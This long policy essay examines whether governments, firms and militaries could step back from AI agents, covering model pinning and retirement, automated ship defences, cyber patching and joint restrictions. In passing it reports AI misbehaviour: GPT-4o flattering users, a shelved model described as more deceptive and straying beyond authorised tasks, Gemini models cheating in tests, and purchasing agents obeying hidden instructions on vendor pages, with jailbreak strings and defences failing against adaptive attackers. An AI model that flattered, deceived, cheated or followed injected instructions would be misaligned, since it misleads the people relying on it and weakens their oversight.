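People also disagree about whether the replacements are as good as Claude. In March an IT contractor called Claude the best model and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He was defending his own policy, but he could still be right, because the rival models had improved in the meantime. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That official blamed the government's unclassified platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

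Saunders's estimate was too pessimistic if the October statement is true. He was describing the normal certification process, but the department hurried. It also had several suppliers eager for the work, which a firm using a more specialised agent might not have. No one has published figures for the money spent, work lost or mistakes made because of the change.

### A dispute over terms of use

The Pentagon left Anthropic for reasons other than Claude's performance. The California court found that, apart from the argument over restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about how Claude performed. The government's lawyers cited one incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested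 that the agency was dissatisfied.

In its April order, the appeals court also called the refusal the impetus for the designation, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September the majority warned that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But this warning was about possible future behavior, and it concerned limits that Anthropic had openly declared.

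The two courts reached opposite results under different laws. The California judge ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, but agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. Even if Anthropic wins, the department would not have to return to Claude.

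So a state left one AI supplier, at real cost, and went to other AI suppliers. These accounts describe no return to human staff, apart from the work that went back to Excel. The exit was also incomplete, since the California judge noted in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. After the change, the department still faced some of the limits it had objected to. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added protections against surveillance after its staff and the public objected.

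The department could leave its supplier because rivals were ready to take over. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind.

### How long an old version stays available

The department could perhaps have kept using the version of Claude it already had. The California court found that Anthropic had no access to the models once they were on the government's systems, so it couldn't have altered them or switched them off. The appeals court's majority answered that Anthropic trains every new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority assumed that an old model soon stops being good enough, which would make it less useful as a fallback.

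Most users reach a model over the internet, and their software specifies it by name. Some names always lead to the newest version, while others include a date and lead to one fixed version. Choosing a dated name is called pinning, and it protects customers from changes they didn't ask for. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March version of GPT-4 with one released three months later and found that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 84 to 51 per cent. A firm pinned to the March version would have avoided the drop.

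But a pinned version is available only until the supplier retires it. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. If the manufacturer needs three months to test a new purchasing agent, it has to start before the notice arrives or spend a month relying on an agent it hasn't finished testing.

Suppliers retire models because each one they offer ties up computers and staff. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a company that has them can run the model again. An old Claude is therefore unlikely to be lost for good, but the promise gives customers no right to use one. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it kept open to paying subscribers after retiring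 it in January 2026.

A customer with more bargaining power could ask for such a right in its contract. Firms that buy important software sometimes have the supplier deposit the code with a third party, which releases it if the supplier goes out of business. The same arrangement could work for model weights, although a supplier whose business depends on keeping them secret would probably resist.

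Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the safest choice in this respect. The developer can't withdraw a copy that the manufacturer already holds, change how it behaves or raise its price. But the manufacturer would have to run the model on its own or rented computers and keep it secure. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the leading ones, and many governments would rule them out because they come from Chinese companies.

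### When developers went back

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. It later said its tests before release had not measured flattery, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong.

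Going back was about as easy in this case as it could be, because the previous version was only days old, nobody had rebuilt their work around the new one, and users could see the fault in their own conversations. Small overpayments on thousands of orders, by contrast, might stay hidden for a year, and by then the supplier may have retired the last version without the fault.

Customers who want an older model back need enough others to want it too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After many customers complained and asked for GPT-4o back, OpenAI restored it to paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any retirement. At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each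 day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably several hundred thousand people, but too few for OpenAI to keep the model.

A developer can avoid the need to go back to an older model by not releasing a faulty one. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Customers kept using earlier models, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so they lost about a month of progress and had nothing to undo. This protection works only if the developer finds the fault and is willing to accept the delay.

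Going back can also apply to some requests and not others. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The manufacturer could do something similar by letting an older agent with a good record place routine orders, and using the newest one only for purchases that the older agent handles badly. (Such safeguards also mean that a customer who has chosen one model may sometimes get answers from another.)

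### What a user gives up by going back

Part of the loss from going back to an older model is a higher price for the same performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or roughly 3.6-fold in six months. Sometimes it falls faster. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra was already in use in September.

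Suppose the manufacturer uses the cheapest model that can do its purchasing well and pays a million rupees a year in fees. At these rates, an equally good model from six months ago would cost 3.6 million, and one from a year ago would cost 13 million, which is more than the 10 million it used to pay its ten buyers. These are upper estimates, because suppliers often cut the prices of older models and a firm that runs an open-weight copy benefits from cheaper computing. The cost of answering benchmark questions may also have fallen faster than the cost of ordinary office work.

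The other part is ability, and the loss varies widely between tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out how to act in unfamiliar game-like environments. The leading models scored under 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent. A user who depended on that kind of ability and went back to a model from eight months earlier would lose nearly all of it.

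Forecasting shows a different pattern. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question that summer. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it was 20 points a year before that. A user who went back from the summer systems to the spring ones would have lost very little forecasting performance, but going back another year would have meant losing a great deal.

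A firm therefore loses most by returning to an older model when it uses AI for tasks that AI has only just learned to do. Ordering consumables is probably no longer one of them. If last year's agents already bought screws and lubricant competently, the manufacturer would lose mainly money by switching back, and it could pay for the older model with what it saves by avoiding overpayments. A firm that relies on AI for new research, or whose rivals' agents find better deals every few months, may have no older model worth returning to.

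### Whether an older model is better understood

An older model has a track record, and people who have used it for months know which of its answers to check. Kahn worries about switching to another model because she expects people to keep looking for the old model's mistakes for a while, when the new one makes different ones. Going back to a familiar model should cause less of this trouble, provided the people who knew its usual mistakes are still there.

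But a long record can mislead. If the old agent always overpaid by 2 per cent and nobody compared the prices it paid with the market, its record would look faultless. The record also covers only the conditions the agent has faced. A version that has never encountered a vendor's page with hidden instructions may follow those instructions the first time it does.

Newer models are not reliably better or worse in this respect. GPT-6.1 Astra would apparently have been a step backwards, but in Gray Swan's tests Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 per cent of runs, against 62.8 per cent for the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison is loose because Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models, but an owner who went back to the earlier model could have ended up with much more cheating.

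Testing the two versions is a better guide than their age, and testing is easier with software than with people. The manufacturer could give both versions the same thousand past purchases overnight and compare what each would have paid, which it could not ask a retired buyer to do. This test would miss any fault that appears only when an agent deals with live vendors, so the manufacturer should also give the older version a small share of real orders before relying on it.

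### How an old model wears out

A stored model stays the same while the world it works in changes. Vendors alter their catalogues and ordering systems, governments change taxes, and products appear that weren't in the model's training data. The firm can supply much of this information in the agent's instructions. Compensating for the older model's weaker ability to use new software will be harder, and eventually the suppliers of other programs will stop supporting connections to it.

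Attackers may end an older model's usefulness sooner. A prompt that tricks one copy of a model is likely to work on every other copy of the same version, and can keep working if that version never changes. Attackers can practise on an open-weight model privately and indefinitely. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of open models also worked on several commercial ones.

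The firm can add filters that look for suspicious instructions before the agent reads them, and update them without changing the model. But in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them, and most failed more than 90 per cent of the time. An old purchasing agent is safer if it deals only with known vendors and has a low spending limit, because a successful trick then costs the firm little. Armed forces could safely use an old agent for much less time, because their opponents look for such weaknesses.

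This limits how far an old model can help a firm that wants to return to human staff. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 21 months, apart from a brief removal, while the trainee buyer in the earlier example needed five years to become an expert. An old model could keep placing orders while the manufacturer looked for experienced buyers to hire. But to cover the five years needed to train new buyers, the manufacturer would have to run an open-weight copy itself, and by the fifth year that copy would be dealing with vendors, software and attackers that its developer had never tested it against.

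## Whether armed forces and cyber defenders could fight without AI

An armed force that goes back to human decisions may lose ships or a war, while a manufacturer that goes back to human purchasing staff may lose sales to faster rivals. If competition stops anyone from giving up AI agents, it should stop armed forces, though some military tasks leave people much more time to decide than others.

### How long a ship has

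A missile that skims the sea stays below a ship's horizon until it is close. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) puts that horizon at about 10 nautical miles. A supersonic missile covers half a nautical mile a second, so it hits the ship 20 seconds after it appears. People typically take 15 seconds to decide what to do, which leaves five seconds.

The lost seconds matter because no single shot is reliable enough. If each shot destroys a missile with probability p, and the ship can fire M times at each of N missiles, the chance of destroying them all is

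[1 − (1 − p)^M]^N.

Suppose two missiles arrive together, and each shot takes five seconds and has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. An automatic system that starts firing after five seconds has time for three shots at each missile and destroys both 98 per cent of the time. A crew that starts after 15 seconds has time for one shot at each and destroys both 64 per cent of the time.

Prengaman and colleagues concluded that ships need an automatic mode. In that mode, however, the system may fire at something harmless, with little or no time for anyone to stop it.

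Many warships carry such a system as their last defence. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at a missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Every class of US surface combatant has it, as do ships of 24 allied nations, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by its maker, RTX. In January 2024 the destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile (Navy Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). A cruise missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about seven seconds.

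People can sometimes act almost as fast. The commander of another destroyer, the Carney, said his crew had "nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish against ballistic missiles, according to Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. But they had computers to detect and track the missiles. More time doesn't guarantee a good decision, either. When an Iraqi jet attacked the US frigate Stark in 1987, the crew had about two minutes from the first launch, according to a timeline by Station HYPO, a naval history site. A lookout mistook the launch for a distant ship, and the officer in charge put the Phalanx only on standby. The attack killed 37 sailors.

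How much error a commander should accept depends on how likely an attack is. In the example, automatic firing improves the ship's chances in an attack by 34 percentage points. If there is a one in ten chance of an attack today, leaving the system on automatic lowers the ship's risk today by 3.4 points. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the benefit is a thousand times smaller and can justify only a thousandth of the risk of hitting an airliner.

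An air defence crew can easily switch between automatic and manual modes, so it can still stop using the automatic one. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries have had automatic air defences since at least the 1980s but haven't used the automatic modes widely in conflicts.

### What commanders did after automated defences failed

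The Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, gives the best record of how much error commanders have accepted. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles, but they also shot down a British and an American jet, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Two of the eleven targets they shot down, or 18 per cent, were therefore friendly aircraft.

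Commanders then barred crews from using the Patriot's fully automatic mode, according to The National Interest's *Fact*, but they kept the system. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the defence secretary, called the Patriot's performance against missiles a "substantial success". The board recommended giving operators more control, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

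Slowing the Patriot down did little harm because Iraq launched only a few ballistic missiles and its jets never counter-attacked. Commanders facing hundreds of missiles might have left the automatic mode on and accepted the risk to their own pilots.

The Army also kept operators in place to override the system without keeping them skilled enough to do it well. An Army briefing listed "atrophied" air defence skills among the problems, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the general in charge of air defence artillery worried about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation".

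People make the same kind of mistake when they decide for themselves. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the disaster partly to flaws in how the Navy bought and developed software. In December 2024 another cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down an American jet and narrowly missed a second. Investigators blamed a series of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

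Three American F-15s went down over Kuwait in March 2026. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said Kuwaiti air defences had hit them by mistake. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later reported that a Kuwaiti fighter had probably fired the missiles, which would make the case less like the Patriot incidents. Such cases are too few to show whether people or automatic systems hit friendly aircraft more often.

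### Planning and choosing targets

Officers usually have hours or days to plan an operation, depending on how fast the enemy moves. Suppose an enemy missile launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes. Analysts without AI who need 50 minutes to find it and get approval to strike will always be too late, while analysts with AI who need 15 minutes will often be in time. Both groups are fast enough if the target is a bridge, because it stays where it is.

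In 2026 American forces used AI mainly for work of this second kind. A Reuters report in Air Force Times describes AI being used to target weapons, help plan operations, handle classified material and analyse information, and says the Pentagon used Claude in operations against Iran. It doesn't say how many people the AI replaced, and there seems to be no public count.

In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army corps using the Maven system in exercises needed about 20 people to match a targeting team of roughly 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. AI doesn't explain the whole difference, because an exercise is easier than a war and other computers had also improved. But if the figure is even roughly right, the corps could not stop using AI and keep the same pace without many more analysts, and it could accept a slower pace only if the enemy was also slow.

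Scharre said in October 2025 that the tens of thousands of drones at the front in Ukraine were mostly under remote control and did not work together. Jamming, which cuts the link between pilot and drone, has pushed both sides towards automation. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that drones able to guide themselves hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for other drones. On those figures, a force that gave up self-guidance would need about five times as many drones for the same number of hits. It could instead use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, as both armies already do, because the cable cannot be jammed and leaves the pilot in control.

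### Whether fighting will outrun people

Scharre thinks machines may eventually take over much more of the fighting. He describes what some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to control. Swarms of drones on both sides would react to each other along a whole front, while commanders gave only general directions. He thinks this might take several decades. The Institute for National Strategic Studies summarises a similar idea from General John Allen, who calls it "hyperwar".

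Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, are more worried about how such a war would start. If two swarms face each other at close range in a crisis, their software must react to signs of attack within a split second. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could set off a counter-attack, and the other swarm would respond. Nobody could test this beforehand, because neither side has the other's software. Altmann and Sauer compare it to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which ended after automatic safeguards suspended trading, but no authority can suspend a war.

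Autonomous weapons also give armed forces a reason to keep people in the chain of decisions, because the weapons could destroy their own side's forces faster than anyone could intervene. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities. He argues that states will take fewer risks with AI in nuclear weapons if they are confident that they could still retaliate after an attack. A state whose missile submarines would survive can wait to check whether a warning is real. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to assess a computer warning of five American missiles, and he correctly judged it a false alarm.

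Much of this dispute depends on whether faster decisions are better even when their quality is lower. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America would respond if its competitors used machines whose decisions were bad but faster. Against a missile 20 seconds away, a fast system that makes some mistakes is clearly better than a careful crew that fires too late. In planning a campaign, finishing a day early may not make up for a bad plan.

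War therefore limits the agency loss a state will tolerate, as competition does for firms, but the limit is high. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning with perfectly faithful AI, and a 20 per cent chance if it gives up AI while its enemy does not. It would keep faulty AI as long as its chance of winning stayed above 20 per cent.

As with firms, the limit doesn't cover harm to outsiders, such as civilians killed by mistake. It also doesn't cover the risk of an accidental war. Such a war would hurt both sides, so the risk gives neither a military reason to slow down first.

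### Cyber defence

According to Altmann and Sauer, Robert Work said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than people can react, "like cyber or electronic warfare". Cyber defence was thus one of the first areas where a senior official accepted that people were too slow.

Defenders try to repair, or patch, software flaws before attackers can exploit them. They were already behind before the latest AI models. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of five days to exploit a flaw in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using.

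AI has since made flaws easier to find. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes organisations racing to patch flaws that AI tools have uncovered before hackers can use them, and says this patching can itself cause glitches. The article followed a string of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft blamed its own outage partly on a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.

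Suppose a company's staff can test and install 50 patches a week, but AI finds 80 flaws a week. The backlog grows by 30 a week, or about 1,560 a year. Giving up AI wouldn't solve this, because attackers' AI would still find the flaws and the company would no longer have a list of them. The company could clear the backlog by installing patches without testing them, but this would cause more outages. It will accept more outages because delay has become more dangerous.

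AI can find software flaws and write patches for them. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. People could still decide which patches to install, but they would have to decide quickly.

A defender probably can't return to human-only work while attackers use AI, unless it has much less to defend. It can reduce what it has to defend by disconnecting some machines from the internet or doing without them. In March 2019 attackers disabled thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company refused to pay a ransom, and its staff ran some production lines by hand and kept records on paper, with help from retired workers who returned. The attack cost tens of millions of dollars, but much of the company kept working. This fallback required people who could make aluminium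 without the computers, but they didn't need cyber defence skills.

### Training to fight without the tools

Unlike most firms, armed forces have enemies who will try to take their tools away, which gives them a reason to keep fallbacks. The US Air Force has jammed satellite navigation during its own exercises so that pilots learn to cope without it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s and started again in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. Restarting was easy because merchant marine officers had never stopped learning the skill.

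As a fallback, human planning without AI may be adequate for some tasks and far too slow for others. Similarly, a navigator using the stars can usually fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for guiding a missile.

There is less evidence that units practise working without AI. The Pentagon staff went back to Excel because they lost access to Claude, and the Reuters report mentions no drill that had prepared them.

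Such training also prepares units mainly for a temporary loss, which the enemy may share. Jamming often disrupts satellite navigation for everyone nearby, but if a state gives up AI out of distrust, its enemy can still use AI. A short drill can also hide how much capacity has been lost. If 20 analysts with AI do the work of 2,000, the same 20 without AI may pass a drill by choosing a few targets well, but they could handle only about 1 per cent of the usual number. An army that kept 200 trained analysts could handle a tenth, and would have to decide in advance which targets mattered most.

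Those analysts could also help check the AI. If they regularly chose targets from the same intelligence without seeing the AI's choices, commanders could compare the two lists and investigate the differences. Commanders would then have some idea of the AI's error rate before a war, when they could still safely switch it off.

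## Whether a whole sector can step back together

A state can seldom count on its enemy to give up AI at the same time, but competing firms often share a government that can require them all to do so. Firms may therefore be unable to give up their AI agents individually but able to do so together. This view falls between the view that firms can always stop using agents and the view that competition prevents them from stopping.

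### Schelling's hockey players

In 1969 the ice hockey player Teddy Green suffered a severe head injury from an opponent's stick, yet other professionals kept playing without helmets. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes one who thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". Many players believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who skate without helmets almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots.

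Suppose a helmet's protection is worth 3 to a player. A player without a helmet gains an advantage worth 5 over opponents who wear one, and the opponents lose the same amount. The table shows what one player gets.

| | Opponents wear helmets | Opponents play bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| This player wears a helmet | 3 | −2 |
| This player plays bareheaded | 5 | 0 |

Whatever the opponents do, the player gains 2 by leaving the helmet off. So everyone plays without one and gets 0, although they would each get 3 if they all wore helmets. A league rule requiring helmets removes the disadvantage of wearing one, because opponents can no longer gain an edge by going without. Schelling adds that a rule can change how a choice looks. Nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires. Similarly, a manager who employs human buyers because the law requires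 it doesn't have to justify employing them to shareholders.

The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but only for new players, and the last player without one retired in 1997. Most players already wore helmets when the rule took effect, so wearing one was probably less of a disadvantage than many had feared. Firms may also overestimate what they would lose by holding back from using AI agents.

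A joint rule helps owners only if each firm's use of AI harms the others. If the manufacturer's agents overpay and it alone bears the loss, its owners can compare the agents with human buyers and choose whichever costs less. Firms harm each other if one automates to win customers from its rivals and the rivals then do the same, or if each stops training buyers because it expects to hire buyers trained by other firms.

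A joint return to human purchasing can also hurt customers. If agents buy a part for 95 rupees and people buy it for 100, customers will probably pay most of the difference. Schelling warned that the people who escape such a dilemma may be "conspirators organizing a monopoly". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Manufacturers that privately agreed to give up AI purchasing would risk similar penalties. They would need a law or a contract with a union, since American competition law largely exempts union contracts.

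### A lasting tax or a temporary transfer

The two earlier economic models of automation lead to different policies. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, no voluntary agreement holds. In the earlier example, five firms each earned 20 million rupees with human staff and 16 million once all had automated. If four agreed to keep their staff and the fifth automated, the four would earn 18 million each and the fifth 24 million. But any of the four could raise its profit to 22 million by automating too, leaving the other three with 16 million each, the same as with no agreement. Firms also can't easily see how much their rivals have automated.

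Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax equal to the sales that a firm's automation costs its rivals, which is 8 million here. An automating firm would save 6 million, lose 2 million of its own sales and pay 8 million in tax, so it would keep its staff. Unlike rivals, the government could check payrolls and purchasing records. A tax on profits would not work, because it takes the same share of a firm's profit whether or not the firm automates. The automation tax would have to stay in place, because automating would become profitable again as soon as the tax ended. It could shrink if the revenue funded retraining that helped laid-off workers find jobs that paid as well as their old ones.

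Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep full teams of specialists. In their case, a firm that rebuilt its team alone lost 4 million a year, plus 2 million a year in rebuilding costs. If one firm in five had a team and each automated firm paid 2 million, the firm with a team would receive 8 million. Because it would also avoid the 2 million payment, having a team would be worth 10 million more than before, compared with automating. Other firms would then rebuild. Once every firm had a team, the payments would stop, and each firm would earn 38 million, compared with 34 million if it gave up its team. The arrangement needs no public money. It resembles rules in California and China under which carmakers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. Tesla sold $6.5 billion of credits under such programmes from 2023 to 2025.

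The policies differ because a joint return to human staff sustains itself only in Banerjee and Wang's model, where each firm's salaries help pay for the others' teams. In 1973, Schelling drew the same distinction between choices that people keep to once they expect others to do the same, such as which side of the road to drive on, and choices that need enforcement.

One can tell which policy an industry needs by asking whether a firm would cheat by using agents if all its rivals had gone back to people. The manufacturer would, because agents cost less than human buyers no matter how many its rivals employ. A town's law offices might not, if their clients are local and will pay more for a specialist's work.

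Taxes on AI don't always cover the uses that would have to be taxed in these models. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on each unit of text that an AI model processes, with cloud computing companies checking the amounts. Its main purpose is to replace the revenue that governments lose when people stop earning wages. The proposal would exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else, so the manufacturer's purchasing agents would presumably escape the tax.

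### Restrictions that have been tried

Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under their contract, a studio cannot credit AI as a writer or make a writer use it, and must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees. The contract binds all the major studios, so none can undercut the others by dropping its writers. The union can take violations to arbitration.

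The contract also sets a minimum number of writers for most series, from three on short seasons to six on long ones. This probably does more to preserve the skill than the clauses on AI, because junior writers learn by working with experienced ones. But the contract cannot make studios order series. The union counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than the season before, after the strike and a fall in the number of shows.

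Dockworkers on the US east and Gulf coasts have a stricter rule. After a three-day strike in October 2024, they won a six-year contract that kept an existing ban on fully automated terminals. Employers may introduce semi-automated cranes if they provide jobs to go with them. Cranes are hard to hide, and the union can close ports from Maine to Texas at once. Importers have few alternatives, since cargo for New York has to land nearby. The ban may also do little harm to productivity. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than others.

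Early modern Japan is the usual example of a country that gave up a superior weapon. Japanese armies used many guns in the late sixteenth century. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described how the Tokugawa government then licensed gunsmiths and ordered fewer guns, until swords dominated again. Historians have objected that Japan never gave up guns. David Howell described in 2009 how farmers kept many of them to hunt and to scare animals off their crops, and feudal lords kept theirs in storage.

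The government also had little need for new guns, because it had defeated its rivals and fought no major war for two centuries after the 1630s. Japan is poor evidence that rivals can agree to hold back, because interest in better guns faded after competition had ended. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan began to rearm.

Rivals have at least made statements about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them, as the United States, Britain and France had already done. Neither president offered inspections, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promise is being kept. States that could still retaliate after an attack also give up little by making it. The statement allows both countries to use AI to analyse the warnings a president would act on.

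### Banning AI or keeping a fallback

Both union contracts restrict what employers may automate. A government could instead let every firm use AI agents but require each to remain able to operate without them.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already does something like this for banks and insurers. A bank that buys computing services for an important function must document, test and review an exit plan. The plan must identify alternatives and show how the bank would move the work to another supplier or in-house without disrupting its customers. Contracts must also require the old supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

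Such a rule could have helped Britain's tax authority, which spent more than a decade trying to leave its contractors. But the act does not require a bank to keep people who can do the work, so a bank could comply by using a second AI supplier, whose agents might have the same faults.

A stronger rule could require manufacturers to place a tenth of their orders through human buyers who don't see the agents' choices. All domestic rivals would bear the cost, so none would gain by dismissing its last buyers, and firms would have less reason to leave training to each other. The rule would also cost much less than a ban. In the earlier example, ten buyers cost the manufacturer 10 million rupees a year and its agents cost 1 million. A ban would therefore add 9 million a year, while keeping two buyers alongside the agents would add 2 million. Small firms that can't keep even one buyer could pay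 for a shared buying office.

Requiring firms to keep a fallback would not make it profitable for one firm to stop using agents while its rivals' agents bought more cheaply. But it would lower the cost of switching back and keep a joint return possible. It would help most when agents across the industry go wrong at once.

### The proposals of 2026

AI companies describe their position much as Schelling described the hockey players'. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favoured slowing down if every competitor did too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no laboratory could risk starting one alone.

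*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which quotes the January exchange, models two developers whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would destroy both. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop in time to limit the danger. If each finds out only after a delay, they may race until the disaster happens, because a developer that stopped would fall behind before its rival responded. They may also keep racing if each suspects that the other would never stop.

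Faster detection doesn't always help, because it reduces what a developer loses by stopping first but also makes it more tempting to wait until the other side has stopped. The model assumes that a developer which stops can never restart, so it describes a permanent halt better than a pause of a few months.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted governments to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

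In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of progress. The speed limit would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

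Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that with this wait, AI able to do nearly all office work would arrive about three and a half to five months later, though he calls the estimate highly uncertain. The manufacturer needs five years to train a buyer, so even a five-month delay would cover only a twelfth of that time. The wait would also apply only to AI research, so the manufacturer could use the new model for purchasing straight away.

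Three proposals were before the US Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and one would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These measures apply to developers, and the article doesn't describe any requirement for firms that use AI to keep a fallback.

Blocking a model can force its users to stop using it at short notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls. A firm whose agents ran only on Fable 5 would have needed another model or people to do the work.

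Tax credits for firms that retain their staff would help users stop using agents more directly than any other idea in these plans. They are a minor part of an essay Amodei published in June, as summarised in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Such a credit would pay for part of a fallback if it kept experienced buyers working on real orders, but not if it kept them on the payroll in other jobs.

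Slowing developers could still help users indirectly by giving owners more time to find faults while they employ people who could take over. But none of the pacing plans requires owners to use that time.

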